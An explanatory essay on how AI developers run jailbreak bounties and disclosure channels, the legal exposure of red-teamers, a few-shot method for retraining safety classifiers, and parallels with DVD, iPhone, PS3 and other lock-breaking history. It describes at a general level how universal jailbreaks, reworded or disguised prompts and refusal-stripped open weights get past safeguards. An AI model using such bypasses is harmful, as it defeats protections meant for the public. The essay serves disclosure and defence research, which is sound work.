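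In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was about to test one, with rewards of up to $15,000. By March 2026 it was offering up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, and that July OpenAI doubled its own reward to $50,000.

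### From discovery to report

Before reporting a jailbreak as universal, the finder has to show that it works on many questions the model should refuse. This testing breaks the developer's usage rules and may look the same as misuse to a monitoring system. Anthropic gives the people it accepts into its biology programme free access to its latest model and classifiers for authorised testing. Everyone else has to test on an ordinary account, which the company can close.

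The evidence can also be dangerous. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, now a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of the model giving step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, with the guidance redacted. He used the address that xAI's bounty rules give for problems with its models, and got only an automated reply. He described this in an August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, written with Adam Gleave. This is only his account, and xAI may have acted on the report without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is working on a fix, and so doesn't know how long to stay silent.

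Developers have other ways to learn about jailbreaks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes contracts with outside companies that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen keys. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past traffic. It checks these against traffic from the bounty, since it knows that the participants are attacking the model and can see whether the classifiers detect them. Anthropic says that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days has hurt its standing with those customers, but lets it study and fix jailbreaks.

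### The developers' channels

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Their main programmes differ a good deal:

| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about a jailbreak without permission, even after a fix |
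| Anthropic, cybersecurity (Fable 5) | Anyone | None | The findings, once the finder and Anthropic have agreed on timing |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Nothing that the non-disclosure agreement covers, which includes all prompts and findings |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of the biology programme. The programme runs all year, and participants try to get the model to answer a set of harmful questions that Anthropic gives them privately. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, on a sliding scale that it applies at its sole discretion using an internal grading guide. Participants may disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not describe the questions, the classifiers or the other participants.

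Anthropic launched the cybersecurity programme when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open here because of outside pressure, since the government had just shut down its model over a cyber jailbreak. That is plausible, but there is also a reason to be stricter about biology, since a leaked recipe for a pathogen can't be taken back. This would justify keeping the model's answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a participant can't even mention, years later, that Anthropic fixed a jailbreak.

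From April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this temporary biology bounty into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also runs a public bounty for other safety problems, which excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may decide case by case to reward reports of other flaws if they lead directly to harm and it can fix them with specific steps. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, one team sorts reports for both this public bounty and the company's ordinary security bounty, and can move reports between them.

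Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which cover traditional security problems such as stolen data and hijacked accounts. Google instead points people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and could label an answer as unsafe, but had no way to describe the method that produced it. They got no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints comes with a warning that Google may take no action.

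Excluding jailbreaks from one programme isn't a problem if the company handles them somewhere else. Anthropic also excludes them from its public bounty for software flaws, but gives an email address for reporting them. According to Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), anyone can use an online form to submit a universal jailbreak that extracts information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, at least for Anthropic, when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere to disclose such a jailbreak safely. Their complaint is still partly fair, because Anthropic doesn't promise people who use the form a reply, a reward or a date for a fix.

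The programmes also leave gaps. Both closed bounties set questions about biology, so a jailbreak for chemical or nuclear weapons doesn't clearly qualify for either. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme initially covered only Fable 5, and it excludes fraud, which the company treats separately from hacking.

### The case against broad secrecy and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a finder shouldn't publish a working jailbreak before the developer has had time to fix it, but they object to confidentiality agreements that last indefinitely. In ordinary software security, they write, a finder used to wait a few months at most before publishing and could meanwhile warn other affected companies. A member of a closed AI bounty may be unable to warn other companies or to publish even after a few months.

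This matters most for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. If a participant in Anthropic's biology programme finds one that also works on Gemini, it isn't clear that they may tell Google, so Gemini could stay vulnerable after Anthropic has fixed its own model. The terms also have no exception for telling a government. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the essay why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation about its own flaws, when they may not even get paid.

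Some capable people probably refuse to take part in bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite critical comments about OpenAI's biology bounty from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One commenter said the work was well within their interests but the agreement was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many good testers stay away. Pliny, who has a long record of finding jailbreaks, is a firmer example, having refused to take part in an earlier Anthropic bounty.

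The other complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves, although they benefit from low scores. In a bounty, the developer has to pay for whatever it accepts, and a clean result is useful publicity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (Insurance Journal, 2026). Being able to make such a claim gives a company a reason to classify a borderline finding as narrow rather than universal.

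None of this shows that companies have graded dishonestly. Anthropic announced the successful attacks in its 2025 public contest, and OpenAI disclosed the UK institute's jailbreaks in its system card for GPT-5.6. But both companies were under some scrutiny in those cases. A lone participant who disagrees with a grade in a closed programme has much less influence, and can't ask the public to judge without breaking the agreement.

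Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from keeping good records of reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help someone prove negligence. They also point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of a bill that would have limited its liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew some of that support. The testimony is evidence that OpenAI cared about liability, but only weak evidence that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

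They propose four changes that developers could make on their own:

- Non-disclosure agreements would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but a finder could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers would publish their grading criteria, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off and the case would appear in published statistics.
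- Programmes would run all year and cover more kinds of harm.
- Companies would regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with one another.

0DIN, a third party, already publishes its criteria for accepting jailbreaks. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* lists five standard tests, and a jailbreak must score at least 70% on four of them and 80% on the other. It must also work on at least one model from outside xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because 0DIN considers those companies' models too permissive. Because researchers can check their results before submitting them, they can predict whether 0DIN will accept a jailbreak, which neither closed bounty allows.

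### Why developers want secrecy

A jailbreak can still be useful to an attacker after the developer fixes it, because changing a few words may get it working again or it may work on a competitor's model. A detailed account of a 2025 jailbreak may also teach people how to think about 2026 classifiers. Peng and colleagues, whose research on fixes Anthropic later adopted, warn that attackers who know how a developer repairs its safeguards may be able to design attacks that evade the method.

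The test questions are kept secret for other reasons. A list of the questions that matter most for building a biological weapon would help someone trying to build one. It would also let participants prepare for those particular questions, so the test would no longer measure whether a jailbreak was universal. Grading guides have the same problem, because a guide that rewards specific technical details has to list them.

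These are good reasons to keep prompts, questions and answer keys confidential, but much weaker reasons to hide how many jailbreak reports a company received, how serious it thought the jailbreaks were or how long it took to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish those figures, none of which would help an attacker much.

### Fixing a jailbreak from a few examples

The quickest kind of fix leaves the main model alone and retrains the classifier that guards it. Because people reword prompts, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested ways of blocking a whole technique after seeing it only once. Their best method worked like this:

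1. The developer obtains one successful example of the jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the trick and writes about 1,000 new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. The developer trains the classifier on these prompts, mixed with ordinary harmless messages.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless messages as before.

The researchers tried this on six jailbreak techniques and three language models, including GPT-4o. After one example of each technique, the jailbreaks' success rate fell by 99.6%. They also tested a variant of each technique, for instance one that used a different code to disguise the request. The classifier had no examples of these variants, and their success rate fell by 93.6%.

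Most of the improvement came from the invented examples. When the researchers trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the one real example, jailbreaks succeeded about 12% of the time on average, counting originals and variants together. When they used the full set of invented examples, the average fell to about 1.3%. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to search for, worked well against techniques the model had been shown but noticeably less well against variants.

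A retrained classifier's training examples all imitate the same original, so it can miss a variant that changes a feature they share. Peng and colleagues also chose their variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting a prompt until it got past the repaired classifier. The 93.6% figure is therefore probably optimistic for a determined attacker. Their method also depends on the developer noticing the first successful attack, which they assumed the developer could do by checking answers afterwards.

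Anthropic later tested the idea on prompts from human attackers. It took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, sorted them by date, and trained a classifier on new prompts generated from the first half. On the second half, the success rate dropped from 11% to 0.53%. This is better evidence than a test on variants invented by researchers, because people wrote the later prompts in real attempts to win a bounty. But they were trying to get past the old classifier, and nobody in this test was trying to beat the new one.

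Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though Anthropic said that deploying it could take days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of test sets such as difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9% before the fix. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless biology would probably reduce these errors.

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both are right about some jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2025 plan allowed 1 to 10 days for problems that adjusting classifiers could solve, and weeks to months for attacks that revealed a fundamental weakness. Slow repairs are still a poor reason to refuse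 reports, because a company can't start long-term work on a weakness it hasn't heard about. It may also be able to limit the damage in the meantime by closing accounts.

How often the slow repairs come up matters a great deal. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the public would have a highly effective universal jailbreak for its protected models on no more than one day in every five to ten. If such jailbreaks appear one at a time, the share of days on which one is available is roughly

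days to fix ÷ days between discoveries

If each jailbreak takes 10 days to fix, a new one could appear every 100 days and jailbreaks would still be available only a tenth of the time. A deep flaw that takes 60 days to fix could appear only once every 600 days, with no other jailbreaks in between, to stay within the same limit.

Since the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic has said that it will start preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It has also promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak already being used to devastate power grids or banks, so most reports will wait longer. Its draft severity scale gives confidential jailbreaks lower scores, so if Anthropic handles reports strictly by severity, it will get to privately reported jailbreaks later.

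### How long a fix can wait

A private report protects the public only until somebody else finds the same jailbreak. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that other people have a 5% chance of rediscovering it in any month. The chance that someone does so within *t* days is

1 − 0.95^(*t*/30)

The risk is 2.4% if the developer fixes the jailbreak in 14 days and 14% if the fix takes 90 days. A public post exposes the jailbreak from the first day.

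Nobody knows the real rate for jailbreaks, and it could be much higher than 5%, because many people try variations on the same few ideas. The delay matters more when rediscovery is quick:

| Time until the fix | Risk at 5% a month | Risk at 30% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4% | 15% |
| 90 days | 14% | 66% |

A finder may still be tempted to publish if the developer responds faster to public posts than to private reports. If the chance of rediscovery is 5% a month and a private report waits 90 days for a fix, somebody else will have the jailbreak for an average of 6.6 days. A public post that got it fixed in three days would mean fewer days of exposure. But everyone who read the post would have the jailbreak during that time, while the person who rediscovers it may be one hobbyist who tells nobody. Private reporting is nearly always safer if the developer acts within a couple of weeks.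 The choice is much harder if the developer doesn't reply at all.

Software researchers deal with slow companies by setting a deadline, after which they publish the flaw even if it hasn't been fixed. The deadline could be shorter for a hosted model than for most software, because the provider can repair the model on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. But publishing an unfixed jailbreak could be more dangerous than publishing an unfixed software flaw, because customers can at least switch off a flawed program, while the potential victims of a biological weapon can't protect themselves by reading about a jailbreak. A deadline has little purpose for open-weight models, since the developer can't repair the copies people already have.

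### The researcher's legal position

Someone who tests a model without an invitation from its developer usually breaches the terms of service, which forbid attempts to get harmful answers. The normal penalty is a closed account. That may be enough to deter an academic who needs the same model for other work, even without a lawsuit.

Anthropic offers a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who test its software in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Anthropic alone decides whether somebody acted in good faith. Jailbreaks are outside the scope of that bounty, so it isn't clear that the promise covers them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also excludes anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions or who demands payment as a condition of disclosure.

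The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone who is allowed to use a system doesn't break one important part of the law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. This helps a jailbreaker with a valid account, but a prosecutor could still argue that a classifier is a barrier around part of the system, and that getting past it is closer to breaking in. Someone who uses a stolen key can't rely on *Van Buren*, whatever their motive.

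Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The researcher must aim to test or correct a security flaw and try to avoid harming the public. The department also said breaking a website's terms of service shouldn't be enough for a federal charge. But the policy doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. It is also uncertain whether getting a chatbot to describe a poison counts as finding a "security flaw", since nobody's data is at risk.

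US copyright law adds another uncertainty, because Section 1201 forbids people to get round technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can make exemptions, such as the one for iPhone jailbreaking in 2010. In October 2024 the Librarian refused one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own services, such as their power to close accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. The refusal therefore left it unclear whether jailbreaking a chatbot is legal. The next exemptions are due in October 2027, so a successful new petition would bring no relief before then.

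Researchers have somewhat better protection under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to take legal action against independent evaluators who test their models in good faith and meet certain conditions. They also can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. They can delay it longer if publication would materially increase the risk, and a company could easily argue that publishing an unfixed biology jailbreak would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, and someone who tests a model at home without contacting the company may not count as an evaluator.

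In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a broader arrangement in which companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because a criminal could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted organisations could vouch for people, and that anyone who lost an account should be able to appeal. Researchers without an institution would still have to rely on the appeal.

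*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a paper by 34 authors that called for protecting researchers from account closures and lawsuits, a standard way to report flaws and a system to coordinate the response. The group also drafted a report template and legal wording that companies could copy. The wording makes a safe harbour easy to adopt, but a company that doesn't want outsiders to test its models can still ignore it.

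Governments now recommend similar promises for ordinary software. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands published a joint guide to working with outside researchers, which includes safe-harbour wording, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). But a promise about computer-crime law may not be enough. The next week's *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that a US federal judge had ordered the deletion of published research on attacking iPhones because of a trade-secrets claim. AI companies treat the design of their classifiers as confidential, so a safe harbour for jailbreak research would need to cover trade secrets too.

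### Reporting through a third party

The software industry has long had an intermediary for flaws that affect more than one company. Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in 1988, after a self-spreading program disrupted much of the early internet. Someone who finds a flaw can send CERT/CC a single report. Its staff contact the affected companies, help them coordinate repairs while the flaw is kept secret, and then publish an advisory. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days even if there is no fix, so no company can suppress the finding indefinitely. In the illustration above, a 45-day wait would carry a 7% risk that someone else finds the flaw before publication.

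The Frontier Model Forum, whose members announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, is a partial substitute for AI companies. The agreement may get word of a jailbreak from Anthropic to Google faster than an outsider could. It doesn't help a finder whose report nobody has accepted, and it leaves out xAI, which isn't a member. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

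In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and sends the report to everyone who needs it. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), examines 12 existing reporting systems and finds that people often don't know what to report or where. It also finds that people fill in several forms about the same flaw, and that the organisations that receive them rarely pass them on.

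FLARE-AI can send reports to the platform that CERT/CC already uses for software. Specialists at CERT/CC and in a related AI security team review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The reviewers don't work for the developer, so they have less reason to downplay a finding. They would still need experts in biology or chemistry to judge some answers, and probably the developer's help to work out why a jailbreak succeeds.

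The tool was only a demonstration at its release. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, said it delivered reports to just a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. If it grows, its operators will have to deal with many poor reports. Software maintainers already struggle with the number of flaws that people find using AI, and Anthropic's software bounty rejects AI-written reports that turn out to be false or purely theoretical. A central collection of unfixed jailbreaks for every major model would also be worth stealing, so the operators would need to protect it about as carefully as the developers protect their own collections.

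An intermediary can record when a developer received a report and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness, but it can't make the developer fix anything. If a jailbreak is too dangerous to publish, the intermediary could announce after a deadline that the weakness remains unfixed, without describing the method. Barton-Cooper sent his report to xAI without an intermediary, so the public had no way to know he had sent it until he wrote about it himself ten months later.

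## What earlier software locks show

Companies put locks on digital products for decades before anyone jailbroke a chatbot, and hackers broke most of the famous locks, with varying results. Film studios went on making money from DVDs after hackers broke the encryption, while Apple eventually made iPhones so hard to break into that few hobbyists still manage it.

### DVD encryption

Film studios introduced DVDs in early 1997. A digital copy, unlike a copy of a videotape, is as good as the original, so the studios worried about piracy and scrambled the films with an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Only a player with the right secret keys could unscramble a disc. Manufacturers could get the keys for a modest fee if they promised that their machines wouldn't make copies.

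CSS lasted about two and a half years. In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms analysed a licensed player and worked out the algorithm and keys. They wrote DeCSS, a free program that turned a protected DVD into an ordinary video file. Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described these events in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, his August 2000 ruling in a lawsuit that eight film studios brought against a hacker magazine for posting the program.

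The studios couldn't simply replace CSS, because millions of players in people's homes relied on it, so they went after the people who distributed DeCSS. Some websites removed the program when the studios threatened them, but hundreds of others offered it. In January 2000 Kaplan ordered the magazine to take its copy down. It did, but kept linking to other sites that had one, and by July its list had grown to nearly 500.

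The magazine argued that a permanent order would come too late to do any good. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him but issued the order anyway, partly because defendants could otherwise avoid such orders by encouraging other people to break the law too. An appeals court upheld his ruling in 2001, according to The IT Law Wiki. The industry did worse in California, where it sued Andrew Bunner for revealing a trade secret. PBS (2003) reported his lawyer's argument that the code might no longer be a secret after spreading around the world, and a state appeals court accepted this in 2004.

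Kaplan explained the studios' difficulty by comparing DeCSS to a contagious disease. Closing a poisoned well ends the outbreak it caused, but a contagious disease keeps spreading even if doctors find the first patient. DeCSS could spread the same way because everyone who downloaded it could pass on a perfect copy.

Suppose each site with a copy leads to two more sites posting one every week. After ten weeks, one site becomes 3^10, or about 59,000. If lawyers shut down half of all the sites each week, the number grows by only 50% a week and reaches about 58. Takedowns can therefore slow the spread a great deal, though they can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

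The break did little immediate damage to the DVD business. A decrypted film took up at least 4.3 gigabytes, which was a lot in 2000. The studios' expert compressed one to fit on a blank CD, but he needed 10 to 20 hours to get the sound back in sync with the picture. Sending the result over the internet could take from a few minutes on a fast university network to more than six hours. Most people found it easier to rent the disc, and DVD sales kept growing for years.

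### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft employees, who stressed that they weren't speaking for the company, made a general argument about locks of this kind. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for the networks and tools people use to share digital content, from CDs copied for friends to file-sharing services. They made three assumptions:

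- Some people will be able to copy anything that a company distributes widely.
- People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link those people to one another.

It follows that one person who gets through a lock can supply everybody else. Suppose 10 million people own a protected film, and one in 100,000 of them can break the protection. If they couldn't share, 100 people would have an unprotected copy. If they can share freely, all 10 million can have one. A lock that is ten times harder to break reduces the number of experts to ten but doesn't change the result. Even if only one person in 10 million had the skill, the chance that at least one owner has it would be

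1 − (1 − 10^−7)^10,000,000 ≈ 63%

People can share the method of breaking a lock as well as the film it protects. Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if what someone learns from breaking one copy lets everyone else break theirs ("break once, break everywhere"). Their main example was CSS, the encryption used on DVDs. In a stronger system, each device would need its own attack, but an attacker could still share whatever they had taken from their own device.

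"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" accepts that locks can sometimes work. Its argument covers mass-market goods, not military or industrial secrets that few people hold. It also depends on how far and how fast copies spread. If a copy could reach everyone instantly, even a sophisticated lock would fail, but if people shared only within isolated groups of friends, a weak one would work well. Real networks fall in between, and some have weak points. Napster, an early music-sharing service, kept a central index of files, so the record companies could attack it in court. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and those users weren't anonymous.

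Biddle and colleagues also thought that locks could reduce a company's sales, because a customer who buys a protected song gets something less useful than the free pirated copy. They expected sellers to make more money by competing with pirates on convenience and price.

### The iPhone

When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, owners could run only software that Apple had approved. Within weeks hobbyists had found ways round the restriction. They called this jailbreaking, a word that chatbot users later borrowed. By 2010 the practice was popular around the world, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Loses Control* (2010).

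In July 2010, the Librarian of Congress exempted iPhone jailbreaking from the copyright law against breaking digital locks, at the request of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010) gives the reasons. A typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes of a program of more than 8 million, and people did it for private use on phones they owned. Apple said jailbreaking would harm its reputation and the iPhone's "ecosystem", but the Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, concluded that copyright law wasn't meant to prevent that kind of harm.

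The exemption protected people who jailbroke their own phones, but not anyone who offered jailbreaking as a service. EFF pointed out at the time that Apple could still use contracts and technical measures to hinder jailbreaking. The Librarian of Congress renewed the exemption in 2024 for phones, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers, and nobody objected, according to the Federal Register (2024).

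Apple got much further with technical measures than it had with copyright law. A jailbreak depends on a flaw that Apple hasn't fixed, and as the company added more layers of protection, jailbreakers increasingly had to find several flaws that worked together. Spyware companies wanted the same flaws. Zerodium, a company that bought flaws and resold them to governments, offered $1 million in 2015 for a way to jailbreak an iPhone remotely, and up to $2 million by 2019. Apple's top reward for reporting a flaw rose from $200,000 in 2016 to $1 million in 2019 and $2 million in 2025.

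A hobbyist who published a jailbreak for free gave up the chance to earn that money and showed Apple what to fix. Public jailbreaks became rarer, and many of the later ones worked only on older phones or older software. An important exception came in 2019, when a researcher published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of most iPhones sold between 2011 and 2017. Apple couldn't fix it with an update, so those phones could still be jailbroken.

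Prices also rise when governments want more spyware, so they are an imperfect measure of difficulty. Demand for jailbreaks probably fell too, because Apple gradually added many of the features that people had jailbroken their phones to get. The lock mainly kept out the public. Spyware companies such as NSO Group still found ways into iPhones for customers who could pay.

### The PlayStation 3

Sony's PlayStation 3, released in November 2006, was supposed to run only software that carried Sony's digital signature. The signer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Sony also let owners install the Linux operating system, which probably reduced hobbyists' interest in attacking the console. Sony removed that option in April 2010, after George Hotz, who had unlocked the iPhone from its phone network as a teenager, announced that he had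 gained deep access to the PlayStation's system.

The lock lasted nearly four years, until sellers brought out a USB device in August 2010 that made the console run copied games. Sony blocked the device with an update. That December, a group called fail0verflow revealed a more serious mistake: Sony's signing process needed a new random number each time, but Sony had reused the same one, so outsiders could calculate the secret key. In January 2011 Hotz published an important key, along with code that let a PlayStation run other operating systems. According to International Business Times' *Sony Settles Lawsuit Against PlayStation Hacker*, this meant it could also run pirated games. His defenders replied that he was only restoring a feature Sony had removed.

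Sony asked a court that month for a restraining order against Hotz and others (Graft, 2011, *Sony, Hotz Settle PS3 Hacking Lawsuit*). The two sides reached an agreement in principle on 31 March, according to Sony's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011). According to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Hotz accepted a permanent injunction against getting into any Sony product without permission or publishing ways to do so. He could owe up to $250,000 if he broke it (GameSpot, *Sony/Hotz settlement details surface*). Gizmodo Australia called the settlement a win for Hotz because he only had to stop publishing information that was already all over the internet.

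Sony had more success with its online service, because it could still decide which consoles connected to its servers. It couldn't take back the key, but it barred modified consoles from the PlayStation Network and closed the hole on consoles that installed a later update. An owner could refuse the update and keep running unapproved software, but then lost online play and had trouble with newer games.

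### Copy protection on PC games

Since 2014, publishers have used Denuvo, a commercial system that makes PC games hard to copy. Small groups and a few skilled individuals try to remove it, and they sometimes succeed within days of a game's release. In January 2017, crackers took five days to remove it from *Resident Evil 7*. Other games take months or are never cracked.

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, used this variation to estimate how much money the protection saves. He studied 86 protected games released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He treated the timing of a crack as roughly random and compared games that had already been cracked with similar games that hadn't. Expensive or well-reviewed games weren't cracked any faster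 than others, so the difference in revenue probably came from piracy rather than the games' quality.

Cracked games earned an average of 15% less in the first twelve weeks after release, with a median loss of 20%, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. After that, most games earned so little that a crack made almost no difference. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* puts the average loss at 19%, with a loss of 20% for games cracked in the first week and 5% for games cracked after six weeks.

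By those last figures, a game that would earn $10 million without piracy loses $2 million if someone cracks it in the first week and $500,000 if someone cracks it after six weeks. Delaying the crack by those extra weeks therefore saves about $1.5 million, even though the lock eventually fails. Biddle and colleagues thought sellers would probably do better without locks. Volckmann's results suggest they were wrong about the first three months after a game's release and roughly right about the time after that.

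Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so Volckmann had to estimate revenue from user reviews and player numbers. He compared protected games with one another, so his estimates leave out the price of Denuvo and any sales lost to customers who refuse to buy protected games. He thought publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks at little cost, and might win some of those customers back.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

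In early 2021, people often couldn't buy graphics cards for games because others were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That February, Nvidia released a new card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia sold separate cards for miners.

The first version of Nvidia's mining limiter lasted less than three weeks. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver, the software that controls the card, without the full limiter. In May it began selling cards with a revised limiter, which failed gradually. By August one mining program could run these cards at about 70% of their normal speed, and in May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, released software that restored full speed. By then an extortion group called Lapsus$ had also stolen data from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the limiter.

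Miners could use the full bypass for only about four months before Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter had slowed them down for most of the time since its release. It is hard to tell how much this helped gamers, because cards stayed expensive for most of that time and miners could still use them at reduced speed.

Of the five locks, Nvidia's mining limiter most resembles an AI safeguard. Nvidia sold the cards to everybody and tried to block one use of them, whereas the studios and Sony tried to keep out anyone without permission. The limiter had to distinguish mining from other heavy work by its pattern, and programmers got round it by changing how their software used the card. Disguised requests pose the same problem for a safety classifier.

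### Repairing a hosted model

A DVD pressed in 1997 will always have the same weak encryption, but the provider of a hosted model can change its safeguards for every user at once, sometimes within days. Users can't keep the old version by refusing an update.

The darknet argument therefore applies only partly to hosted models. Jailbreaks leak and people copy them, as the argument predicts. But a copied jailbreak works only if the provider's server answers the prompt, whereas a copied film plays without the studio's help. This puts the provider in about the same position as Sony with its online network, and in a much better one than the studios.

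A jailbreak may work again after a fix if someone rewords it, and the fix can't undo answers the model has already given. If a jailbroken model writes a working exploit, people can share it as they shared DeCSS, even after the developer changes the classifier. Central control is therefore more useful against an attacker who needs the model's help for weeks than against one who needs a single answer.

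### Open weights and leaked keys

Open-weight models fit the darknet argument almost perfectly, because one person who removes the refusals can supply the modified model to everyone else. Meta failed to recall LLaMA after the 2023 leak, a problem much like the one Sony had with its key.

AI developers have one advantage over film studios, because stolen weights give people access to only one model. When hackers broke CSS, they opened nearly every film that studios had released on DVD or would release later. If somebody stole the weights of Mythos 5, the thief would gain no access to its successor, and the stolen copy would slowly fall behind the best models.

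Repackaging of altered models is concentrated in a few accounts, as Biddle and colleagues noticed file sharing was on Gnutella. Pressure on the largest accounts would probably work about as well as the studios' legal threats did.

### Lawsuits

The lawsuits against the magazine and Hotz stopped those defendants from publishing the information but didn't make it secret again. AI companies should expect similar results. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 disrupted a business that depended on a website and a supply of stolen keys. A court order against someone who posted a jailbreak would do much less, because others could repost it within minutes.

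Copyright law is also an awkward tool for AI companies. The iPhone exemption depended partly on the finding that Apple was protecting its business rather than its copyright. AI safeguards mostly protect the public, which is even further from copyright's purpose. The Librarian refused an exemption for AI research in 2024, but the Copyright Office clarified that common research techniques don't by themselves break the law against circumvention, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A Commerce Department agency disagreed in part, according to the Federal Register, because it thought certain prompts might break that law.

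### Who can find a jailbreak

Few people could have broken CSS or found Sony's mistake with random numbers, but millions could use the result. Beginners often found ways to bypass the early chatbots' safeguards themselves. This makes the darknet argument stronger for lightly protected models, since a larger share of users can find the first bypass.

The best-protected models may be getting harder to jailbreak, as the iPhone did, since experts now need hours instead of minutes to find a universal jailbreak for them. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal biology jailbreak is a fortieth of Apple's top reward, but Apple's is for attacks that can take over a phone without its owner doing anything, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable.

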